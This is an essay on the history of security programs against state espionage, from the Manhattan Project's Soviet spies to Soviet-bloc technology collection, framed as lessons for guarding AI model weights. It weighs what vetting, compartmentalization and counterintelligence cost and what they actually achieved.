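# Costly security programs against state espionage: the historical record and what it implies for AI weights

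## How secrets are guarded, how states steal them, and how to judge the result

Much of the modern defense against state espionage took shape in the Manhattan Project, the American program that began in 1942 and built the first atomic bomb. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the project as the template for later secret programs. The project's managers divided information among the staff, hid the budget, disguised the sites and told Congress as little as they could, and Soviet spies got inside anyway. Since then, governments and companies have spent heavily to keep weapons designs, ciphers, aircraft and software from foreign intelligence services, but have lost many of them. The weights of advanced AI models are the newest candidate for protection on this scale. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model,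 and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model.

A secret's security regime is all the measures that protect it. A penetration is a case in which a foreign state obtained protected information despite the regime.

### What a security regime consists of

Before an agency grants someone access to secrets, it vets their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and it repeats the inquiry from time to time. In the United States, the depth of the inquiry depends on how sensitive the information is. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if they expect its disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. These definitions appear in the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the American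 classification system. In fiscal 2024 the office examined nine of the guides that officials follow when they classify information and found faults in eight.

Vetting also does nothing about people who never apply for a clearance, or who have already lost one. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel-security research center, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 44 percent held no current clearance. Part of that figure reflects the wider range of crimes that prosecutors now treat as espionage, such as violating export controls. But some of those without clearances got classified material through accomplices, from memory or by theft, and others had kept it from an earlier job. Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory,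 lost his access in 2011 and retired with technical data on the network that controls American military satellites. He later sold two thumb drives of it for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent he believed was a Chinese representative.

Compartmentalization means giving each person only the part of a secret that their work needs. A clearance is then necessary but not sufficient for seeing any given part, which limits what a single spy can deliver. It also makes the work less efficient, because engineers who cannot see each other's results repeat each other's mistakes. A few people still have to see the whole program in order to run it, so they remain worth great effort to a foreign intelligence service.

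Guarded sites add fences, searches and locked rooms. Separate networks protect data in a similar way. The computers that hold the secret have no connection to the internet, so a thief needs a person or a device to cross the boundary. This inconveniences staff daily, because they must also cross the boundary to bring in a software update or take out a result.

The remaining part is counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. Its officers watch embassies, follow suspects, run stings like the one that caught Orr and try to read the other side's communications. The number of cases they handle is a poor measure of their success. According to the official history quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Manhattan Project's agents handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, most of them apparently loose talk, and about 100 suspected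 espionage cases. The Soviet Union's best sources in the project kept reporting throughout.

### The routes that states use

An insider is someone with authorized access who passes on a secret or misuses it. In each of Herbig's three periods, at least half of the Americans who spied had volunteered: 51 percent of those who began between 1947 and 1979, 64 percent in the 1980s and 59 percent afterwards. Popular accounts, by contrast, tend to show a foreign officer seducing or blackmailing a clerk. Volunteers usually began by telephoning an embassy or walking into one, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassy doors. A security program that trains staff only to recognize an approach from a foreigner therefore misses volunteers, who are the more common case.

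Technical bugs are devices that collect information inside a protected place without any employee's knowledge. The best-known example is a listening device hidden in a carved Great Seal of the United States that Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow in 1945. American technicians did not find it until 1952.

In a network intrusion, the thief breaks into the victim's computers from a distance. The theft is complete only with exfiltration, which means moving the stolen data out of the victim's systems. Intruders can work from their own country, out of reach of arrest, and can try again after each failure. Herbig thought that direct theft across networks threatened to make spies obsolete. Insiders have also turned to electronic files, which made up 3 percent of the recorded forms in which the earliest group prepared its material and 28 percent in the group since 1990. One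 small drive holds more than a Cold War spy could photograph in years.

Finally, a state can go around the security regime through a supplier or partner, such as a subcontractor, an allied government that shares the secret, or a firm whose software runs inside the building. Michael Aaron Dennis cites A. Q. Khan as an example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. Pakistan appears to have learned how to enrich uranium through Khan's work at URENCO, a European uranium-enrichment company, though Dennis cautions that this holds if the news reports can be trusted.

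### Four questions about any theft

Cases as different as a radioman with a camera and an intrusion into a software company become comparable if one asks the same things of each:

- What did the security regime cost, in money and in lost work?
- What got out, and when?
- How long did the theft go unnoticed?
- What did the thief gain?

The only regular figures on the cost of protecting secrets are American, and they cover the whole government. The Federation of American Scientists reported a total of $9.2 billion for 2005, including clearances, physical security and protection for classified computers, in both industry and government. The total for 2007 was $9.91 billion, and the Federation of American Scientists (2008) noted that the oversight office gave no opinion in its report on whether that was too much, too little or about right. The National Coalition for History gave $10.17 billion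 for fiscal 2010. That sum covered government alone and left out the CIA and several other intelligence agencies, which presumably hold some of the most expensive secrets. For fiscal 2017, infoDOCKET (2018) relayed an estimate of over $18.39 billion.

These totals rise, but they do not measure the same thing from year to year, and their components are even harder to compare. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had fallen sharply and recovered or agencies had changed their accounting. No figure in the series shows the spending on a particular secret, and nobody adds up the lost work.

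The value of a stolen secret depends on how complete it is and when it was stolen. A drawing of a weapon is worth less when its owner is about to replace the weapon than it was five years earlier, and half a design may be worth much less than half as much as the whole.

Detection lag is the time between the start of a theft and the victim's discovery of it. During that time, the victim keeps trusting people, machines and codes that the thief already controls. Herbig's data give a rough idea of how long insiders go undetected. Of the Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 37 percent spied for five years or more. The share fell to 26 percent for those who began in the 1980s and 18 percent for those who began later, a decline Herbig called heartening for counterespionage.

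I̶t̶ is less heartening on a closer look.

In the 1980s the authorities intercepted 39 percent of offenders before they had passed anything. Many of these were young enlisted men trying to make some money, and their failures pull down the average length of a spying career. Among those who did pass something, the share who lasted five years or more was about 40 percent for the earliest group, 42 percent for the 1980s and 25 percent since 1990. The drop since 1990 is partly an artifact, because the data end in 2015 and someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then. A spy may also stop long before anyone finds out, so the length of a spying career usually understates how long detection took.

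Victims of espionage commission a damage assessment, an official study of what was lost and what the thief could do with it. The assessors seldom know exactly which pages were taken, so to be safe they assume the spy took everything within reach. That assumption is sensible for deciding which codes to change, but it overestimates what the other side gained from the theft.

### Why a theft does not settle the matter

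Whether anyone stole the secret is a poor test of a security program by itself, because a program that fails to prevent theft can still delay it and limit what is taken. Suppose a secret will matter for ten years. Under lax security, a rival gets all of it after one year, while under strict security the rival gets half of it after six. Both programs failed, but the strict one delayed the theft by five years and protected half the material. A secret may also stay safe because no foreign service wanted it, in which case the security program deserves little credit.

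Judging a security program means comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same secret under weaker security, which nobody observed. Historians can instead look at how the same foreign service fared against a less guarded target, or at how long a country without spies took to reach the same result. Both comparisons are imperfect because states aim their best people at the secrets they want most, and those are usually the best guarded.

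The comparison should also include how security affects the thief's resources and the owner's progress. Better security forces a thief to use more money, people and time and to accept more risk of exposure, which leaves an intelligence service with less for other targets. It also slows the owner. If compartments delay the thief by eighteen months and the owner's program by twelve, the owner's lead grows by only six months. In a race, even security that prevents all theft can do more harm than good if it slows the owner too much.

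### Designs, keys and working copies

How much a theft is worth depends a great deal on what sort of thing the secret is.

A design records how to make something, but using it takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and organizations hold and documents do not carry. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so copy and send. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that tacit knowledge is so crucial to building nuclear weapons that if designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented. The builders of the first bomb had underrated tacit knowledge. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised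 Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

Dennis makes the more modest claim that a program without tacit knowledge will probably not stop, but will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. His best example is Livermore, a second weapons laboratory that the United States set up in 1952. Its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests fizzled, and one did not even bring down the tower that held the device. But they were also trying new materials and a quite different kind of weapon, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the failures. Pakistan is perhaps a closer parallel to theft. It reportedly received bomb blueprints from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and Dennis judges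 that the gift hardly sped up its program.

This protection weakens over time, though. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first only one gifted technician per laboratory could make work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

A stolen key is small and immediately useful. A cipher key lets its holder read messages. A signing key is a secret number that lets its holder issue digital credentials others accept as genuine, so one key can open many accounts. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who spied for the Soviet Union for almost two decades until 1985, sold cipher keys. The Soviets did not need to understand how the Navy had made them; they needed only the enciphered messages and a suitable machine. But the owner of a key can replace it, unlike a design that a rival has already read, so nearly all of the harm from a stolen key occurs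 before the theft is detected.

A working copy is something that anyone with the right equipment can run. The American weapons laboratories' simulation programs, which designers call codes, come close. They predict what happens inside a nuclear weapon as it detonates, and Dennis cites research finding that 10 to 30 percent of all American nuclear tests served to check such predictions. A state that stole the codes and had a large enough computer would get some of the benefit of tests it never carried out, but only some, because interpreting the output takes judgment. The laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. AI weights seem to be a clearer example of a working copy, because they can be used without a designer at hand. Unlike a key, a working copy stays useful after the owner discovers the theft.

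### Where the evidence comes from, and how it errs

Much of what historians know about Soviet espionage in the 1940s rests on Venona, an American program that decrypted Soviet intelligence telegrams. William Crowell, then deputy director of the National Security Agency, vouched for the translations in the CIA's *Venona* (1996) as authentic. The dispute is over what they prove. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr treated them as hard evidence, while their critic, in The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, answered the question of reliability with "yes and no". A declassified study from the codebreakers' own side, released by the U.S. Department of Defense, warns readers not to take a name in Soviet traffic as certain proof that the person had secret dealings with Soviet intelligence.

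A count of known spies based on the Venona cables is too low because analysts never identified many of the cover names, as the Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) shows. Cover names also changed (Julius Rosenberg had three), so a careless reader may count one person several times. The cables are not always independent of other evidence. According to EBSCO's *Venona Cables Are Declassified*, the FBI agent Robert Lamphere used confessions to help identify the people behind the cover names, and Canadian officers contributed what they had learned from a Soviet cipher clerk who defected in 1945. When an identification came from a confession, the cable is not independent evidence for it.

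Defectors tend to exaggerate, because their welcome depends on having something to tell and they may use rumor to fill in what their own service's compartments kept from them. They can be extremely valuable when they name a real spy, but they are guessing when they estimate how many others there are.

Court records, by contrast, understate damage, because prosecutors charge what they can prove and are willing to discuss in public, and a plea bargain may leave the rest undisclosed. Herbig warns that open sources often omit how a spy passed information, to protect the methods that caught him, so a blank in the data means only that nobody revealed the method. Court records can also make espionage look more successful than it was, because a sting like Orr's produces a conviction even though no foreign state received anything.

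The findings of official inquiries depend on who conducts them. An agency examining its own loss has reasons to play down its negligence, whereas a commission appointed by a legislature after a scandal has reasons to find a large loss. Inquiries are hard to replace or check because they draw on classified files that no court or historian sees.

All of these sources start from a theft that somebody noticed. Taylor and Snow (2010) compiled a list of American traitors from public information and acknowledged that it leaves out the undetected ones. The thief's own files can fill that gap, but Haynes and Klehr complain in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks* that most states open their intelligence archives much more slowly than their other records. Even then, the state that committed the theft may control what researchers see. Alexander Vassiliev took his notes in the KGB archives in the mid-1990s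 for a book project supported by Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks*. We have only his summaries and transcriptions of files the service let him see, and the officers who wrote those files had good reason to impress Moscow.

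## The Manhattan Project and its Soviet spies, 1942 to 1949

At least five Soviet agents worked inside the Manhattan Project during the war, four of them at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, commissioned an official history in late 1944, which fills thirty-six volumes according to *Manhattan District History*, a guide from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). Volume 14, on intelligence and security, says that security agents detected attempts at espionage, and wrongly claims that quick action in each case "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood 2014) published that sentence, which was on a page that the declassifiers had left out by mistake.

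### Why Germany came first

German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and American officials believed that the German bomb program was well advanced. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian said they feared that an agent inside the American project might speed up the German one enough for Germany to drop an atomic bomb on London. He said American counterintelligence ranked Germany as its first concern, Japan and Italy about equal behind it, and the Soviet Union, an ally, fourth. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the program's leaders wanted to keep the Axis ignorant of the project so that Germany would have no cause to hurry and the Allies could use the bomb with the greatest surprise.

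Groves later gave a different account. In 1954, at the hearing on the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, he testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. The security program he built fits Haynes's ranking better than it fits this testimony. Its investigators looked hardest at scientists who had recently come from abroad, especially from Axis territory, and by that standard a communist refugee from Hitler may have looked like a fairly good risk. The program also put great effort into keeping the project out of the press, which matters most against an enemy who has nobody inside.

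Groves also needed to keep the secret only until the first bomb fell, so he relaxed security when it threatened to slow the work. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled.

### How the regime worked

The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944 and cost about $2 billion, according to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, which took its workforce figures from the personnel history of the Manhattan District, the Army unit in charge. Turnover was so high that the blog estimates about 485,000 people had worked on the project by the end of the war. Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for security spending, and the surviving records may not be complete enough to calculate one. Edith Truslow, an Army lieutenant who wrote the volume on the administration of Los Alamos, complained that people there had done much of their business orally, for secrecy, and left no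 written record of it.

Staff numbers are the nearest substitute. The District began in June 1942 with a small Protective Security Section and borrowed its counterintelligence from the War Department, where Major John Lansdale handled atomic matters. At the end of 1943 it got its own Counter Intelligence Corps detachment, with 25 officers and 137 enlisted men. Over the next year, the detachment grew to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents in eleven branch offices, according to *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016). That is about one person for every 400 workers at the project's peak. The true burden was larger, because this count leaves out the military police, the civilian guards and the FBI's share of the work.

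Lansdale's responsibilities included 400,000 background investigations. That comes to about 1,300 for each member of the detachment at full strength, so even with the FBI's help, most can hardly have gone beyond a search of files. Investigators went further when the files held little information or raised concerns. Their most famous subject was Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother had been Communists and who had given money to Communist-supported causes. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that he might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

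According to the Nuclear Museum, every worker signed a pledge of silence. At Los Alamos, barbed wire separated the laboratory from the houses, and censors read the mail. They questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about puzzles in his family letters and asked him to stop using coded words.

Compartmentalization touched nearly everything the District did. Under its regulations, managers were to organize employees into small teams that did not discuss each other's work. The National Counterintelligence Center describes how the Army extended this practice to industry. Managers split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one could infer the whole from a part. They forbade suppliers to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and divided orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at one of the uranium plants received a plausible but false explanation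 of what they were making. Most members of Congress did not know what the project was making either. The War Department briefed a handful of congressional leaders only in early 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for a single year.

Censors read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for references to the project, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked all editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. Undercover agents took jobs in offices and plants where they could watch suspects. According to Aftergood, one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, and another rose from bellhop to bell captain within months.

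### The cases that agents caught

Besides the 1,500 or so leaks and the hundred suspected espionage cases, volume 14 records about 200 suspected sabotage cases and corrective action in more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material. The Federation of American Scientists describes a leak inquiry from 1943, when several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

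Retellings have also inflated the figures. A New York Times report that FBI Studies (2014) reposted turned the suspected espionage cases into 100 confirmed ones and the suspected sabotage into 200 acts. The National Counterintelligence Center found no wartime sabotage definitely traceable to enemy agents. Disgruntled employees were probably the ones who drove nails into electric cables at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium.

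The detachment and the FBI did catch real Soviet contacts. In 1943 Joseph Weinberg, a former student of Oppenheimer's who worked on the project at Berkeley, described his work to Steve Nelson, the Communist Party's chief organizer in the area, and offered to help the Soviet Union. The FBI had bugged Nelson's house. The chemist Clarence Hiskey spied for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, until FBI agents following a GRU officer in Chicago saw the two meet. The Army then activated Hiskey's dormant reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that officers handled such people this way because they wanted to stop the loss of secrets without waiting until they could prove a crime.

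Secrecy also hindered counterintelligence. The Army did not tell the FBI about the project, and the bureau took a couple of years to work out that it existed. When the chemist Martin Kamen had lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer in San Francisco in 1944, an Army team and an FBI team were both following him, and neither knew about the other until they met at the restaurant door. Kamen lost his job, although he said that he and the officer had talked about nuclear medicine.

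In all three cases, the suspect had met someone American agents were already watching. The security regime was weak against a spy who avoided people under surveillance.

### Five spies the regime missed

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), though Haynes, in his interview, dated the offer to 1943. The British had cleared Fuchs for their own atomic work, and the Americans accepted British vetting when Britain sent a team of scientists, including Fuchs, to the United States. He worked first in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and then in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he gathered detailed information on the design of the plutonium bomb. After the war he spied on the British program. He confessed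 in January 1950.

Theodore Hall was a prodigy who graduated from Harvard at eighteen. His professors recommended him for the project, and he had little past for an investigator to examine. He learned the purpose of Los Alamos only when he arrived. While on leave in the autumn of 1944, he sought out Soviet intelligence, made contact with some difficulty, and volunteered to spy. He passed on information about implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates. The FBI found out in the early 1950s, and the public in the mid-1990s.

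The Army drafted David Greenglass, a machinist, and assigned him to the Special Engineer Detachment, the project's unit of technically trained soldiers. At Los Alamos he machined models of the explosive lenses for implosion. In late 1944 his wife Ruth recruited him to spy for her brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a large network of communist engineers. Army counterintelligence already had Rosenberg on file as a party member, so he could not safely go to New Mexico, but apparently nobody there connected him with Sergeant Greenglass, his wife's brother. Greenglass confessed in 1950.

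George Koval, the American-born son of communists, moved with his family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s, took an engineering degree in Moscow and joined the GRU. He returned to the United States under his own name. When the Army drafted him, he did not mention his Moscow degree, did very well in its technical tests and was assigned to the Special Engineer Detachment. He handled radiation safety at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio until 1946. Moscow withdrew him before the FBI knew he was a spy. When Vladimir Putin honored him posthumously in 2007, the Kremlin credited him with penetrating the plants that made plutonium, enriched uranium and polonium. It is unclear exactly what he delivered, and Haynes warns that much of what has come out about the GRU may be unreliable.

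Oscar Seborer, an engineer from a communist family in New York, reached Los Alamos in 1944 as a drafted member of the Special Engineer Detachment. The FBI heard about him around 1955 from informants inside the American Communist Party, after he had left for the Soviet bloc. Haynes and Klehr named him publicly only in 2019. The informants said he handed over the "formula" for the bomb, a claim too vague to assess.

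Haynes calls it sheer luck for the Soviets that the Army sent Koval and Greenglass to the project. But Seborer came in through the same detachment as they did, making three of the five, which suggests weak screening as well as luck. The Army chose these men for their skills and moved them quickly to where they were needed.

Vetting also produced false positives. Soviet intelligence courted Oppenheimer for years, and as far as anyone has shown, he refused. A rule strict enough to exclude everyone with communist associations might well have stopped Greenglass, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

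This list is almost certainly incomplete, if only because some cover names in the Venona cables remain unidentified. Rosenberg also recruited Russell McNutt, an engineer for the contractor that designed the gaseous diffusion plant. Two physicists at the allied reactor project in Canada, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, also spied, according to OSTI, though Pontecorvo always denied it. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret papers at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who it was. The Energy Department's historians conclude that probably nobody could have prevented the penetrations, because so many Americans sympathized with communism and the Soviet network was already so large.

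### How Venona exposed the ring

Soviet cables that Venona decrypted described a source who had worked in New York and then moved to Los Alamos. Few senior scientists fitted that description, and the FBI settled on Fuchs. By then he was back in Britain, so the Americans passed the evidence to MI5, the British counterintelligence service. Fuchs confessed after several meetings with an MI5 interrogator, then described a courier whose name he did not know.

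The FBI already suspected Harry Gold, a chemist who had come up in other industrial espionage cases. Agents searched his home and found a map of Santa Fe, which he could not explain. Gold confessed that he had met Fuchs and, on the same trip, an Army sergeant at an apartment in Albuquerque. The FBI used the apartment to identify the sergeant as Greenglass, who named his brother-in-law.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing of each other. But the KGB, as historians usually call the civilian Soviet intelligence service of those years, was short of couriers and broke its own compartmentalization by sending Gold to two of them. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that there would never have been a Rosenberg case without this mistake. That may go too far, since the Venona cables also contained cover names for Julius Rosenberg, his wife Ethel and both Greenglasses,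 and the FBI might have reached them anyway, more slowly. The Rosenbergs were executed in 1953. Greenglass, who cooperated, was sentenced to fifteen years.

Hall went free because the evidence against him came from the Venona cables, which the government would not reveal in open court, and he admitted nothing under questioning. His spying also seemed to have ended, so the FBI dropped the matter. By the time the FBI questioned him, the secrecy around Venona was probably protecting him more than it protected the codebreakers, because the Soviets probably already knew about the program. Kim Philby, their agent in British intelligence, had learned of it when London posted him to Washington in 1949.

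### What Moscow learned

The Soviets did not need spies to learn that a bomb was possible, because any good physicist understood the theory. Scientists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940 to keep them from Germany, but the missing papers also alerted the young physicist Georgii Flerov. He noticed in early 1942 that British and American work on the subject had suddenly stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

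Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that espionage mainly gave the Soviets practical knowledge of which methods worked. Three pieces of that knowledge mattered most for the bomb they built.

The first was how to arrange the uranium in a reactor. Neutrons split uranium-235 best when they are slow, but as they slow down, the far more common uranium-238 absorbs many of them. The chain reaction dies out in an even mixture of natural uranium and graphite. In a lattice, where the uranium sits in separate lumps at regular intervals, the neutrons slow down in the graphite between the lumps, and enough of them survive to sustain the reaction.

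A uranium reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which works in a bomb, as uranium-235 does. Plutonium can be separated from uranium chemically, but uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so separating them takes an enormous plant. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the American uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet project, its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the stolen material from early 1943 and turned toward plutonium.

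In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium made in a reactor gives off stray neutrons. These would start the reaction too early in a simple bomb that fires one piece of metal at another down a gun barrel, and the weapon would fizzle. The laboratory had to turn to implosion, and Soviet intelligence received reports on it from a senior theorist (Fuchs), a junior physicist (Hall) and a machinist (Greenglass). It could check their reports against one another, which also protected it from a double agent. The device that the Soviet Union tested on August 29, 1949 was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico in July 1945.

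The American government published part of this knowledge itself. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, known as the Smyth Report. Groves wanted a clear boundary around what scientists could discuss. Smyth described the graphite reactors, the production of plutonium and the ways of enriching uranium, but left out implosion. A Russian translation was soon in print. After August 1945, even a Soviet project without spies would have known which routes to fissile material worked, so espionage helped mostly with the design of the weapon.

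### How much time the spies saved

The Energy Department's historians say that espionage probably hastened the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. In 1951, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the minimum at 18 months, and Holloway estimated roughly one to two years. These figures are similar, but they all depend on judgments about how quickly the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies.

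A saving near the bottom of that range, or below it, is defensible. For the first two years the Soviets had hardly anyone to use the material. Ord puts their program in 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who took over the atomic project in August 1945, then kept the intelligence from most of the people working on it. He suspected that the Americans might have planted false information, and he also distrusted his own scientists, so he used the stolen results to check theirs. The scientists therefore had to redo much of the work. Using the intelligence this way saved little time, although it may have kept the project from acting on wrong results.

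The other reason is that the Soviet Union had little high-grade uranium ore of its own, while the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's supply by the end of the war. According to Ord, Kurchatov said the uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany brought forward the start of the first plutonium reactor by about a year. That is nearly as much time as the low estimates of what all the spies together saved. The implosion design reached Moscow in 1945, but it could not shorten the wait for plutonium, and the reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did not start until June 1948.

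Haynes argues that espionage had a larger effect, letting the Soviets avoid the Americans' dead ends and finish in a fraction of the time, with a fraction of the money and manpower. The claim about manpower looks doubtful. Nuclear Secrecy cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, somewhat more than the 485,000 it calculates for the American project up to the end of the war. The two totals may include different kinds of work (mining, for instance), but they do not suggest that copying saved much labor. Soviet designers also had a better bomb design of their own by 1949, which they tested in 1951. By their account, that bomb weighed about half as much as their copy of the American one and was nearly twice as powerful. Beria had insisted on the American design for the first test because he knew that it worked.

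The spies therefore seem to have saved the Soviets at most one to two years, and the protection they gave against failure was perhaps as valuable as the time. Even one year could matter greatly. In 1950 Stalin allowed North Korea to invade the South, which he had previously refused to do. Haynes notes that Stalin's stated reasons included the Soviet bomb, the Communist victory in China, and a speech in which the American secretary of state left South Korea outside the area under direct American protection. If the Soviet test had come a year later, he would have had no bomb when the war began.

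### What secrecy cost the project

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, believed compartmentalization had delayed the Americans by about as much time as the spies saved the Soviets. After the war, he told a congressional committee that scientists had failed to realize they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the facts that would have shown this were split among different compartments. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. He also thought the policy did not work well, since important matters leaked through anyway.

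Groves later replied that compartmentalization was "the very heart of security" and had also made the project more efficient. He said people who knew only what their job required would "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity at the Army's expense.

The eighteen-month delay Szilard described is hard to blame on Groves, because it seems to have occurred in 1940 and 1941, when a civilian committee ran the uranium work under rules that already included strict compartmentalization. In the same period, according to Ord, the British sent the Americans a report showing that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible, but Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, filed it without showing it to his scientists. It is hard to say how much of this was due to secrecy and how much to Briggs himself.

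Other complaints do concern the Army's project. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and wrote that the security policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". In June 1943 Groves agreed on rules for exchanges between Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors and plutonium. The rules named who could take part and barred exchanges about production reactors or schedules, and Oppenheimer soon worried that the channels were too narrow. James Franck, a physicist who had worked in Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but he called the country's wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price". Neither these scientists, who saw a loss, nor Groves, who saw a gain in efficiency, could measure the policy's effect.

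The rules were looser inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work, and Groves complained that it allowed too much discussion of the whole project. Oppenheimer answered that the colloquium was good for morale. According to OSTI, they compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not the technicians. This excluded Greenglass, whose reports were the crudest of the three spies', but still admitted Fuchs and Hall.

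## Soviet-bloc theft of Western technology, 1950 to 1989

After the atomic bomb, Soviet intelligence collected Western technology of almost every kind. Gus Weiss lists some early results in *Duping the Soviets*, an article for the CIA's journal. Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine, which powered the MiG-15 fighter. Two former members of Julius Rosenberg's network set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry.

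In response, the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee, or COCOM, in 1949. It kept a list of goods and data that its members agreed not to sell to communist countries. Western security now had to prevent banned sales as well as espionage. The embargo also reduced exports, though perhaps not by much. Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the White House, ran a study of computer exports in the winter of 1973 to 1974. It concluded that the Soviets could not afford many machines, so President Nixon gave up little trade when he barred the sale of the most powerful ones.

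### The shopping lists

The fullest public account of the Soviet system is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The system centered on the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials), which brought together the heads of the ministries that made weapons. Designers in twelve industries told the commission which Western documents and equipment they wanted. The commission turned their requests into numbered lists, with a priority code and a maximum price for each item, and often the name of the firm that had it. It then assigned the items to the KGB, Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), civilian bodies such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade, or the East European services. Each year the ministries estimated what the deliveries had saved them, and the commission reported the totals to the Soviet leadership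 and the collectors.

In one entry from the mid-1970s, the commission asked the KGB for technical documents on three models of IBM's 370 mainframe. In another, it offered up to 170,000 rubles for the kind of memory that cruise missiles needed to navigate. In the early 1980s it set aside 4.5 million rubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors got one, and Soviet engineers copied its design.

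The commission reserved about half a billion rubles a year, which the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion, for such purchases. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors completely filled more than 3,500 requests. By the early 1980s they were working on more than 3,500 requests a year and filling about a third of them. Weiss, who read KGB documents, gives a rate of two-thirds to three-fourths, but his figure covers only the KGB's technology branch and may count requests that took several years to fill.

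The Pentagon took the two-thirds of requests that went unfilled as strong evidence that Western security and export controls had some effect. That seems fair, but requests were also growing by about 15 percent a year, and the ministries would hardly have kept asking for more if the system had disappointed them.

### The collectors

In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect science and technology. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, were mostly trained scientists and engineers who posed as trade officials or science attachés. The Pentagon estimated that the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them on foreign assignment. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology among their other duties. It probably filled two to ten times as many requests as the KGB for several important ministries.

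Détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, let Soviet delegations into American factories, and Line X put its own people on the visitor lists. Weiss recalls that in one agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

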